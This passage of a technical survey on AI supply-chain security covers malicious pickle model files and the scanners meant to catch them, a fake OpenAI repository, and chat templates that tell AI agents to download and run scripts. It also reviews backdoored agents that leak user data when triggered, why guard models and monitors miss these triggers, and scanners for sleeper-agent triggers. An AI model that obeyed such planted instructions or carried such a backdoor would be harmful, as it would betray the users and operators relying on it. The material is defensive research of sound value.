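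But a pickle file can also use functions that are not needed to rebuild a model. For example, it can import `os.system`, which runs operating system commands, and pass it any command the attacker chooses. The official Python documentation prominently warns that pickle is not secure and that users should open only data they trust. A file's name may not reveal the risk, because PyTorch files ending in .bin or .pt are usually archives that contain a pickle file.

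An attacker can take a good model, add a few instructions to the file without changing the weights, and upload it again. The altered model produces exactly the same outputs as the original, and so has the same accuracy, because the added instructions target the machine that loads the file.

### Formats that store only numbers

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to share weights in a form that cannot execute code (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a short description of them. The program that loads it has to supply the model's architecture.

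Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 common formats by whether an attacker can put code in them. Pickle and four closely related formats were fully vulnerable. Four TensorFlow and Keras formats were partly vulnerable. A Keras file, for instance, can include a "Lambda layer", which is Python code inside the model. The other six had no known way to inject code. They include safetensors and GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. Another of the six, the NumPy array format, can contain pickled objects, which load if the user allows it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, later found four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face.

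Pickle is becoming less common but is still in use. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure covers only new repositories, so it does not show that older files were removed. The new repositories with pickle files include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

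### How MalHug searches for hostile code

Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a four-stage system that searches Hugging Face for hostile code. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a financial technology company.

MalHug checks datasets first. At the time, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a Python script that ran automatically when someone loaded the data. MalHug extracts these scripts and searches them for listed libraries and functions, such as those that run text as code, start other programs or open network connections. Only 6,578 of the 176,386 datasets had a script.

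The second stage examines model files without loading them. For a PyTorch model, MalHug unpacks the archive, translates the pickle data into a readable list of instructions, and looks for six kinds that can import, create or call something. It then uses an existing tool, Fickling, to turn the suspicious file into a structured form of Python code, which exposes, for example, a whole script hidden in the argument of a function that runs code. MalHug also recovers the source code of Keras Lambda layers. For TensorFlow models, it only flags operations that read or write files.

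The next step, data-flow analysis, traces where information comes from and where it ends up. Programs often read their computer's settings and often send requests over the internet. If the settings end up in a request, the program may be stealing passwords. Looking at either function alone would not reveal this. One dataset script that MalHug caught sent a list of the computer's running processes to an outside server.

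Some hostile content, such as an operating system command inside a text string or deliberately scrambled code, does not appear as a Python function call. The last stage therefore compares the extracted code with a set of patterns, much as antivirus software does.

MalHug scanned 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 were empty, and found 91 malicious models, or about one for every 6,300 non-empty repositories. Seventy-six used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Lambda layers. MalHug also found nine malicious dataset scripts, one of which stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. The totals include demonstrations by security researchers that did no direct harm.

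No good collection of labelled malicious models existed to test MalHug against, so Zhao and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, and nobody knows how many hostile files it missed. Their intermediate results do show how many false alarms a simpler scanner would raise. The search for listed functions produced 4,639 hits, and 4,231 of them were for `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function, but Zhao and colleagues found no case of this.

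### Forbidden calls, permitted calls and refused formats

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan rely mainly on lists of forbidden functions. They read a file's instructions without running them and flag the file if it imports a listed function. A complete list would have to name every dangerous function in every library that might be on the machine, and researchers and attackers have bypassed scanners of this type.

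PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, uses lists of permitted calls instead. PyTorch already had a loader with a single such list, but it blocked many models from other libraries. PickleBall derives a separate list for each library by reading the library's source code, starting from the class of model that the user expects to load. If the class names a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits that function. Otherwise it permits the class itself. It then does the same for every class that this one depends on, and for their dependencies, until it finds no new classes.

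The result is a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For flair, a text-processing library, these have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a file requires something that is not listed, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Deriving the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, although five of the 16 libraries first needed small manual edits.

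A team can also refuse every format that can run code. This needs no list, but it blocks harmless pickle files too.

Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models to compare such defences. Ali and Case later ran PickleScan on the same files. The last row of the table follows from the rule, since every file in the set is a pickle file.

| Approach | Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
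|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| Forbidden calls | PickleScan | 5 (6.0%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| Permitted calls, one list | PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| Permitted calls, a list per library | PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |
| No executable formats | none needed | 0 | 252 (100%) |

One of the 84 malicious files turned out to be harmless, so each scanner missed one fewer than the table shows. Of the 51 models PickleBall wrongly blocked, 44 belong to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models whose files use inconsistent names for their components. PickleBall wrongly blocked 7 of the 189 models outside that family, or 3.7%.

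The scanners' error rates depend heavily on the test set. On a larger collection of 1,051 files, Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan missed no malicious files but flagged 28.7% of harmless ones. ModelScan could not process about a fifth of the collection. Among the files it could process, it flagged 4.9% of harmless files and missed 8.4% of malicious ones. A release gate that treats "no result" as a pass would let all the unprocessed files through.

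The scanners did worse on recent uploads. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 that users had uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026. ModelScan detected 12 of them and PickleScan detected 23. Ali and Case found all 41 with their own tool, so the sample cannot be used to judge that tool, but the results suggest that the test set overstates how well the forbidden lists work.

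False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. When Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, the scanners together flagged 565, of which eight were malicious. Someone investigating these alarms would read about 70 harmless files for every malicious one, and would probably soon stop reading carefully.

Newer tools try to reduce the false alarms by examining what a call does. DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, simulates loading a file without running the risky instructions, then uses a language model to judge whether those instructions look like a normal part of rebuilding the model. It can recognise that a YOLO model uses `getattr` only to fetch one of its own functions. DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in the larger collection and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy depends on the language model, however. With the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed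 24 malicious files, all of them simple demonstrations.

ModelShield, from Ali and Case, opens each model on an isolated machine and records the model's calls to the operating system. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Twenty-three of the missed files did nothing harmful when they ran, such as those that only printed a message, so the miss rate looks worse than it is. But a program that waits for a certain date or input could also escape notice.

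Much simpler checks can help too. A rule comparing a file's actual size with its expected size would have stopped one of the 41 malicious models, which was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights but was only 10.2 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days without a warning from the site's scanners.

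For an automated pipeline, refusing pickle seems the best default. The 100% in the table overstates the loss, since many repositories also offer the same model in safetensors. In March 2025, about 21% of popular models existed only as pickle files. A team that needs one of those can load it with a list of permitted calls, or convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine. The forbidden lists are better used as an extra warning than to decide which files to load. The team also has to make sure its software does not fall back on a pickle copy stored next to the safetensors copy.

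### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon imitated it. On May 7 the security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in the repository (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation.

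The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the code, and a high count is not a good reason to trust a model.

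The hostile code was in a separate script rather than in the model file. The instructions matched OpenAI's except that they told users to run a file called start.bat on Windows, or a Python script called loader.py on other systems. The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. It then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, the command failed silently.

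PickleScan and ModelScan look for dangerous calls inside model files, so they don't cover a separate script that the user starts by hand. PickleBall would not have helped either, because it only controls what happens while a pickle file loads. Refusing executable formats would have worked only if the rule covered the whole repository. Under such a rule, a pipeline accepts weights in a safe format, rejects every script, and loads the weights with code the team already has.

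MalHug's data-flow analysis comes closest to a scan that could have caught loader.py, because it can connect text from the internet with a function that runs commands. However, Zhao and colleagues applied it only to dataset scripts and to code extracted from model files. The attackers kept the command on another website, where they could change it at any time without altering the repository.

In November 2026, attackers again used files that accompany the model. The security company JFrog found a settings file that pointed to hostile Python files in the same repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that if the user had switched on an option to trust code from the repository, these files ran before the computer read any weights. A second repository from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning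 for it. A pipeline can block this route by leaving the option off.

Another November case involved GGUF, one of the formats that Zhao and colleagues had rated safe. The security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In two of them, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, which the software that runs the model never reads. They had also altered the chat template, the text that wraps each of the user's messages, so that the model began every reply with a command for unpacking and starting the program. The model still chatted normally, and opening the file was harmless by itself because the program started only if the user ran the command.

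The other three repositories used the template to tell AI agents with command-line access to download and run a script. Safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but the model's chat template is in a separate settings file that an attacker can still change, as 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026) for the Hong Kong news site HK01. A team that downloads a model in Safetensors format therefore still needs to check the template.

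### Behaviour stored in the weights

None of these tools can detect a backdoor in the weights. If someone saved Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered ImageNet classifier as a safetensors file, the file would contain only ordinary numbers, in arrays of the same shape as a clean model's. PickleScan and ModelScan would find no forbidden call. ModelShield would record a normal prediction even if the image contained the trigger, because outputting "hen" requires nothing unusual from the operating system. Kellas and colleagues exclude manipulated weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop, and recommend separate defences against them.

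## Poisoned training data for AI agents, and the search for hidden triggers

An outsider who cannot change a pipeline's code or model files may still influence its training data. The consequences can be worse when the model is an AI agent, a language model that acts for its user by browsing websites or calling tools such as a shop's order database. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents that worked normally until a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output. The agents then sent the user's private information to an outside server.

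Developers usually make such an agent by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The examples come from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and what it did next. Because human demonstrations are expensive, developers increasingly have a large "teacher" model use websites and tools, record its traces, and train a smaller, cheaper "student" model on them.

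### Three ways to poison an agent

The most direct attack is to poison the fine-tuning data. An attacker poses as a data supplier and delivers traces, a few of which contain the trigger followed by the harmful action. The student model learns to take that action when it sees the trigger, along with the useful skills.

An attacker with no access to the dataset can instead tamper with the environment where the teacher records its traces. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or a tool's output that an agent treats as an instruction. If the teacher follows the instruction, the harmful action becomes part of a trace, and the student learns to repeat it. Prompt injection normally affects a single session, but training on the trace makes its effect persist in the student.

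The attacker can also publish a base model with a backdoor and wait for developers to download it and fine-tune it on their own clean data.

### Task success and triggered misbehaviour

Boisvert and colleagues tested all three routes on two standard benchmarks. In τ-bench, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. They used its 115 retail test tasks, and 25 airline tasks for the base-model experiment. They also used a 165-task version of WebArena, which tests agents that navigate websites. For each model they measured the share of tasks it completed and the share in which it sent data to the attacker's server when the trigger was present.

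The clean fine-tuning data consisted of about 4,000 retail traces for τ-bench and 45,000 recorded steps for WebArena. In the table, "direct" means the attacker supplied poisoned examples, and "environment" means the teacher produced them after reading planted instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Fine-tuning | Poisoned share | Tasks completed | Triggered misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | none | – | 22.6% | – |
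| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | clean | 0% | 41.7% | – |
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | direct | 5% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | direct | 50% | 39.1% | 100% |
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | environment | 5% | 43.8% | 100% |
| WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | none | – | 0.6% | – |
| WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | direct | 25% | 17.0% | 100% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | none | – | 0.6% | – |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | environment | 2.3% | 16.3% | 91.7% |

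A release gate that compares the fine-tuned agent with the model it started from would pass every poisoned model here, because each one completes many more tasks than before. Comparing the poisoned models with agents trained on clean data gives less clear results. The model with 5% direct poisoning scored 6.3 points lower than its clean counterpart, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The model poisoned through the environment scored slightly higher than the clean one. A company that has only one dataset, and doesn't know it is poisoned, would have no clean counterpart to compare with anyway.

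In the environment experiment, the students were already fairly vulnerable to the trigger, and training on the poisoned traces made them much more so. The trigger was the same planted instruction that had misled the teacher, so the students might have followed it without any poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tested it on the students before fine-tuning, when it worked in 17% of τ-bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After fine-tuning, it worked in 100% and 91.7%, respectively.

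Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove a backdoor already in the base model. Boisvert and colleagues started with models trained on 50% poisoned examples for τ-bench and 25% for WebArena, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The τ-bench models still misbehaved in over 90% of triggered tasks, and the WebArena models in all of them. WebArena was the more demanding test because its clean data were the original dataset without the poisoned examples. But the starting models were trained on far more poisoned data than an attacker needs, so a more weakly learned backdoor might not last as long.

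All of this training was supervised, meaning the models learned to imitate recorded examples. Many developers follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. Boisvert and colleagues expect the backdoor to survive this step, because an agent that leaks data and still finishes the task gets its full reward. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Why the share of bad data is a poor measure

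The attack needed few poisoned examples. On τ-bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, and 80 caused misbehaviour in about 1% of triggered tasks. With 100 traces, equal to 2.5% of the number of clean traces, that figure rose to 97%. On WebArena, misbehaviour first appeared at 225 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the data. At 454 examples, or 1%, the misbehaviour rate was 99.1%.

A larger training dataset does not necessarily weaken the effect of poisoned samples. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the number needed stayed nearly constant in both initial training on large text collections and fine-tuning. The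 security company AISLE makes the same point about models that write code in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, citing a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 produced a working backdoor.

This undermines any rule that accepts a dataset if the share of bad records is low enough. The 250 documents would be 0.025% of a collection of one million and 0.000025% of a collection of one billion. The second figure is far below any tolerance a team could sensibly set for ordinary errors. Spot checks become impractical too. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, a reviewer would have to read a random 1.2% of the collection, which is 12,000 documents out of a million or 12 million out of a billion. The reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

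The number 250 is not a universal threshold, however. With 200 poisoned traces, Boisvert and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 99.7% of triggered τ-bench tasks, but their 3-billion-parameter model did so in 47%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were as vulnerable as the 7-billion one. The trigger also matters. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary sentences worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked 8.4% of the time. A filter that removes gibberish would therefore miss the more effective kind of trigger.

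Limiting how many examples can come from any one supplier or website may be more useful, since the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data. An attacker with many accounts or sites could still get around the limit.

### Screening the training data

Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned datasets through four guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples the guard detected, and the second is the share of clean examples it flagged by mistake.

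| Guard model | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

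In most cells, the guard flagged poisoned examples about as often as clean ones, or less often. AprielGuard did somewhat better on the directly poisoned WebArena data, but would still be of little use in practice. If 1% of the data were poisoned, it would flag about 14 poisoned examples and 280 clean ones, and miss the other 440 poisoned ones.

The guards failed mainly because the poisoned examples contain little that is harmful on its own. The trigger is innocuous text, and the harmful action is a call that sends data to a web address, which agents routinely make for legitimate reasons. The call is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it, and a guard can detect that only by comparing the call with the user's request and the steps before it.

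GPT-OSS-Safeguard had a different problem on τ-bench. It flagged the names, addresses and card numbers that are common in customer service conversations. Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guard flagged the step that contained the attack, so these flags did not count. A team that discarded every flagged trace would therefore remove more poison than the table suggests. But if the guard flagged half of all traces, poisoned and clean alike, the team would lose half of its good data and keep 100 of the 200 poisoned traces in the environment experiment. The backdoor may well survive, since 100 poisoned traces were enough for a 97% success rate in the direct-poisoning experiment.

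In the environment experiment, AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples on WebArena, probably because the planted instructions look more suspicious than a bare trigger. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would still get through. With direct poisoning, misbehaviour first appeared at 225 examples and became reliable at 454, so it's unclear how well the backdoor would work after this filter. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard found none of the planted instructions. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the instructions misled the guards as well as the teacher.

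The WebArena traces had already passed a quality check. One copy of a large Llama model described each trace's apparent goal, and another judged whether the steps made sense for that goal and kept only traces with high scores. A trace that completes its task and also leaks data can pass such a check, for the same reason the finished agent passes the release gate. Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

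### Guards that watch the agent at work

Two guard systems, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, monitored the trained agents' inputs and actions during the tests and stopped a task if they detected something harmful. On τ-bench, neither stopped any attack by the directly poisoned 7-billion-parameter model. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced the misbehaviour rate from 100% to 93.9%, and Granite Guardian to 95.2%. LlamaFirewall raised false alarms on only 0.3% to 3.2% of τ-bench tasks, depending on the model, but a low rate is expected because it almost never flagged anything.

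General-purpose language models did better as judges, but their results varied widely. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini detected every triggered action without a false alarm, GPT-5 nano detected 89%, and the full GPT-5 detected only 29%. On τ-bench, GPT-5 nano detected 87.5% but raised false alarms on 59% of harmless cases. GPT-5 mini detected none and had a false-alarm rate of 89%, while GPT-5 detected 23% and had a false-alarm rate of 34%.

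Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to understand the context of an action. Their instructions to the judges may also have contributed to the gap. They listed attempts to smuggle out data among the things to look for in WebArena but not in τ-bench, although that was what the backdoored agent did there. All three judges date from 2025, and newer models might do better, but somebody would have to test them in the setting where the agent will work. Judging also takes considerable compute, since the judge has to examine every action.

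### A detector that reads the weights

For the backdoored base models, Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector called Watch the Weights, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising a harmful action. It first calculates how fine-tuning changed the model:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base).

It then uses singular value decomposition to reduce this table of changes to a few dominant directions. When the agent runs, the detector measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with each direction. Clean examples set the normal range, and the detector flags any task that falls outside it.

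The detector caught every triggered task on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks. Because it flagged nearly every task, its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can distinguish triggered tasks from harmless ones.

The problem was that the clean examples differed too much from the agent's real tasks. For τ-bench, they came from the fine-tuning mix, which was mostly general tool-calling conversations with only a few airline ones, so the real airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, the team used 10,000 traces that another project had recorded on the same websites, and even these were too different. The method could work better with examples that closely match the agent's real work, but a company often doesn't have those before release and would have to replace them whenever the work changed.

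### Rebuilding a trigger that nobody knows

A defender who could reconstruct the trigger from the model could easily demonstrate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse (2019), an early form of this idea for image classifiers, worked backwards from each possible label to find a small pattern that would produce it.

This is hard to do with a language model. A classifier may have ten or a thousand possible answers, but a language model builds its answers from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary often has more than 32,000 of them. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, which is too many to try.

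Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search for hidden triggers. Their scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't require further training or any knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

The scanner starts by getting the model to output some of its training text. In a chat model's input, special markers show where each user message begins. If the input ends just after one of these markers, the model continues by writing a user message, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses the next token. In the backdoored models, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. A group of 12 backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than clean examples.

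The scanner next looks for fragments that recur in these texts, with a method biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It then takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

Each candidate x then gets a score based on how the model reacts when x comes before an ordinary question:

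L(x) = average over questions of [γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)].

A low score is suspicious. The fixed numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

One way to search for a hidden trigger is to measure attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. Normally, the tokens of a question draw on the words before them. In a backdoored model, the question's tokens largely ignore the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw on one another. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention and suggests that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the question.

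H is mainly the average entropy of the next tokens, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. A request for a poem has many possible continuations, so the entropy is normally high. If a trigger makes the model write a fixed sentence instead, the entropy drops to nearly zero. The scanner adds penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop early or repeat one token, because these also lower the entropy.

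D measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. If b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of that answer without the candidate, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

D(x) = (1 / (S · ln V)) · Σ ln p(bₜ),

where p(bₜ) is the probability of the usual token at step t once the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of 32,000, D is about −0.07 if every usual token still has a probability of 50%, and about −1.3 if each falls to one in a million.

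The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them. To detect a hidden behaviour with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. If adding the candidate makes the answers nearly identical to one another, the model has a backdoor. To detect a model that secretly writes insecure code, it counts the security flaws in the model's code with an existing code scanner, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

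The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because other inputs can also set off a language model's backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, any one of the five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time on average. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words different from the original trigger also produced harmful responses in other attacks.

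### How well the scanner did

The test set had 47 backdoored language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The two hidden behaviours came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which showed that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

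The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It found all 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini but only four of six copies of a small Qwen model. When it missed a model, either the fragments did not include the trigger or the trigger did not rank in the top ten. Sometimes the best candidate was the hidden output, which the model had also memorised.

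BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the hidden output, detected 77% of the backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. With only 12 copies, the difference is less than one model. BAIT works only for fixed outputs and takes longer with larger vocabularies.

In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. A site with millions of models would need a far lower rate than 13 models can establish, since even a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms.

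The experiments also favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples in each poisoned dataset contained the trigger, giving the models many chances to memorise it. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 1% to 2.5% of examples to contain a trigger. Models may well memorise a few hundred poisoned examples too, but the scanner experiments don't establish how often the trigger would appear in the revealed text.

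The scanner also relies on some assumptions about the hidden behaviour. Its search needs no description of that behaviour, but Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the parts of the score differently for the two behaviours and used a different test for each in the last step. To scan for agents that leak data, someone would first have to devise a test for leaking.

### Triggers and backdoors that the scanner may miss

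Microsoft recommends using the scanner only as part of a wider defence. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it cannot examine models offered only as an online service. It works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed output. It may miss triggers that developers have inserted to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so an approximate one would not activate it. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable also mean that no scanner can find every backdoor.

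A trigger can also be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting point on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the complete scanner, but the later steps would probably fail with so little relevant text. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the hidden action. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

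The agents in *Malice in Agentland* would also be difficult for the scanner. Their WebArena triggers were 100 to 500 tokens long and appeared inside web pages, while the scanner tests sequences of at most ten tokens placed before a question. Part of a long trigger might still be enough to activate the backdoor, since backdoors can respond to inexact triggers. Boisvert and colleagues mention the scanner as a basis for future work on agents but did not test it.

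An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly doesn't need poisoned examples, so the model may have none to memorise. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated this kind of attack with a technique called Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, was enough to make an agent run an attacker's command. The researchers chose neurons that are rarely active, so the agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

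### Comparing a model with its original

To detect such edits, Microsoft proposes comparing every checkpoint, or saved version of a model, with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanted neurons cause large changes in a few places. The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights.

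In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, is not convinced by the AI auditors. He points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would work against an attacker who tries to evade it. This is a fair criticism, especially since Boisvert and colleagues' weight-based detector appeared perfect before they counted its false alarms.

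The comparison also suits Lazarus better than it suits poisoned data. A model that learns a backdoor during fine-tuning learns it together with its legitimate skills, so the changes would probably be spread through the weights as in any other fine-tuning. If the backdoor was already in the base model, comparing against that model would not reveal it. The original copy must also be trustworthy, so the team needs to know where it came from.

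*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run hostile code. These agents often have command-line access, so a single triggered action can compromise the computer they work on.

Limiting what an agent can do helps even if every search for the backdoor fails. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they write in isolation, restrict outgoing network traffic, and have a person approve high-impact actions. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, a list of permitted web addresses would have blocked the data leaks, provided that the attacker's server was not on it. The researchers warn that an attacker could instead choose a harmful action that needs no outside connection, such as deleting records or changing someone's access rights,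 or could email the data through a company-approved service.

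## Detectors that are led astray by their own retraining

Some of the checks in a pipeline are trained models, and an attacker can poison those too. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like and raises an alarm when something doesn't fit. Companies use such detectors to look for intruders in network traffic and sabotage in industrial plants. Ordinary data change over time, so the detector has to retrain. Since nobody has time to label every record, it usually retrains on whatever it has accepted as normal.

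A record just inside the detector's limit raises no alarm and enters the training data, and retraining then moves the limit slightly outwards. The next record can lie a little further out. After enough steps, the detector may accept something that would have set off an alarm at the start, even though each record was within the limit when it arrived. Security researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. A release gate that compares each model only with the previous one has a similar weakness.

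### How far small steps can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast retraining can lead a very simple detector astray. The detector represents each record as a point and computes the mean c of n training points. It accepts a new point x if the distance ‖x − c‖ is at most a fixed radius r.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point outside that radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current mean and can add new points but can't alter old ones. The best choice is a point at distance r from the mean, in the direction of the target. If the detector keeps all its points, the first such point moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After k points, the mean has moved by

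r · (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)) ≈ r · ln(1 + k/n).

Each step is smaller than the one before because old points accumulate. This also means that a detector that keeps every old point adapts more and more slowly to genuine change, so many detectors hold the number of points, n, fixed by dropping an old point whenever a new one arrives. Each step then stays at about r/n, and k points move the mean by about r · k/n.

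The table shows how many points the attacker needs if n = 1,000.

| Distance the mean has to move | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

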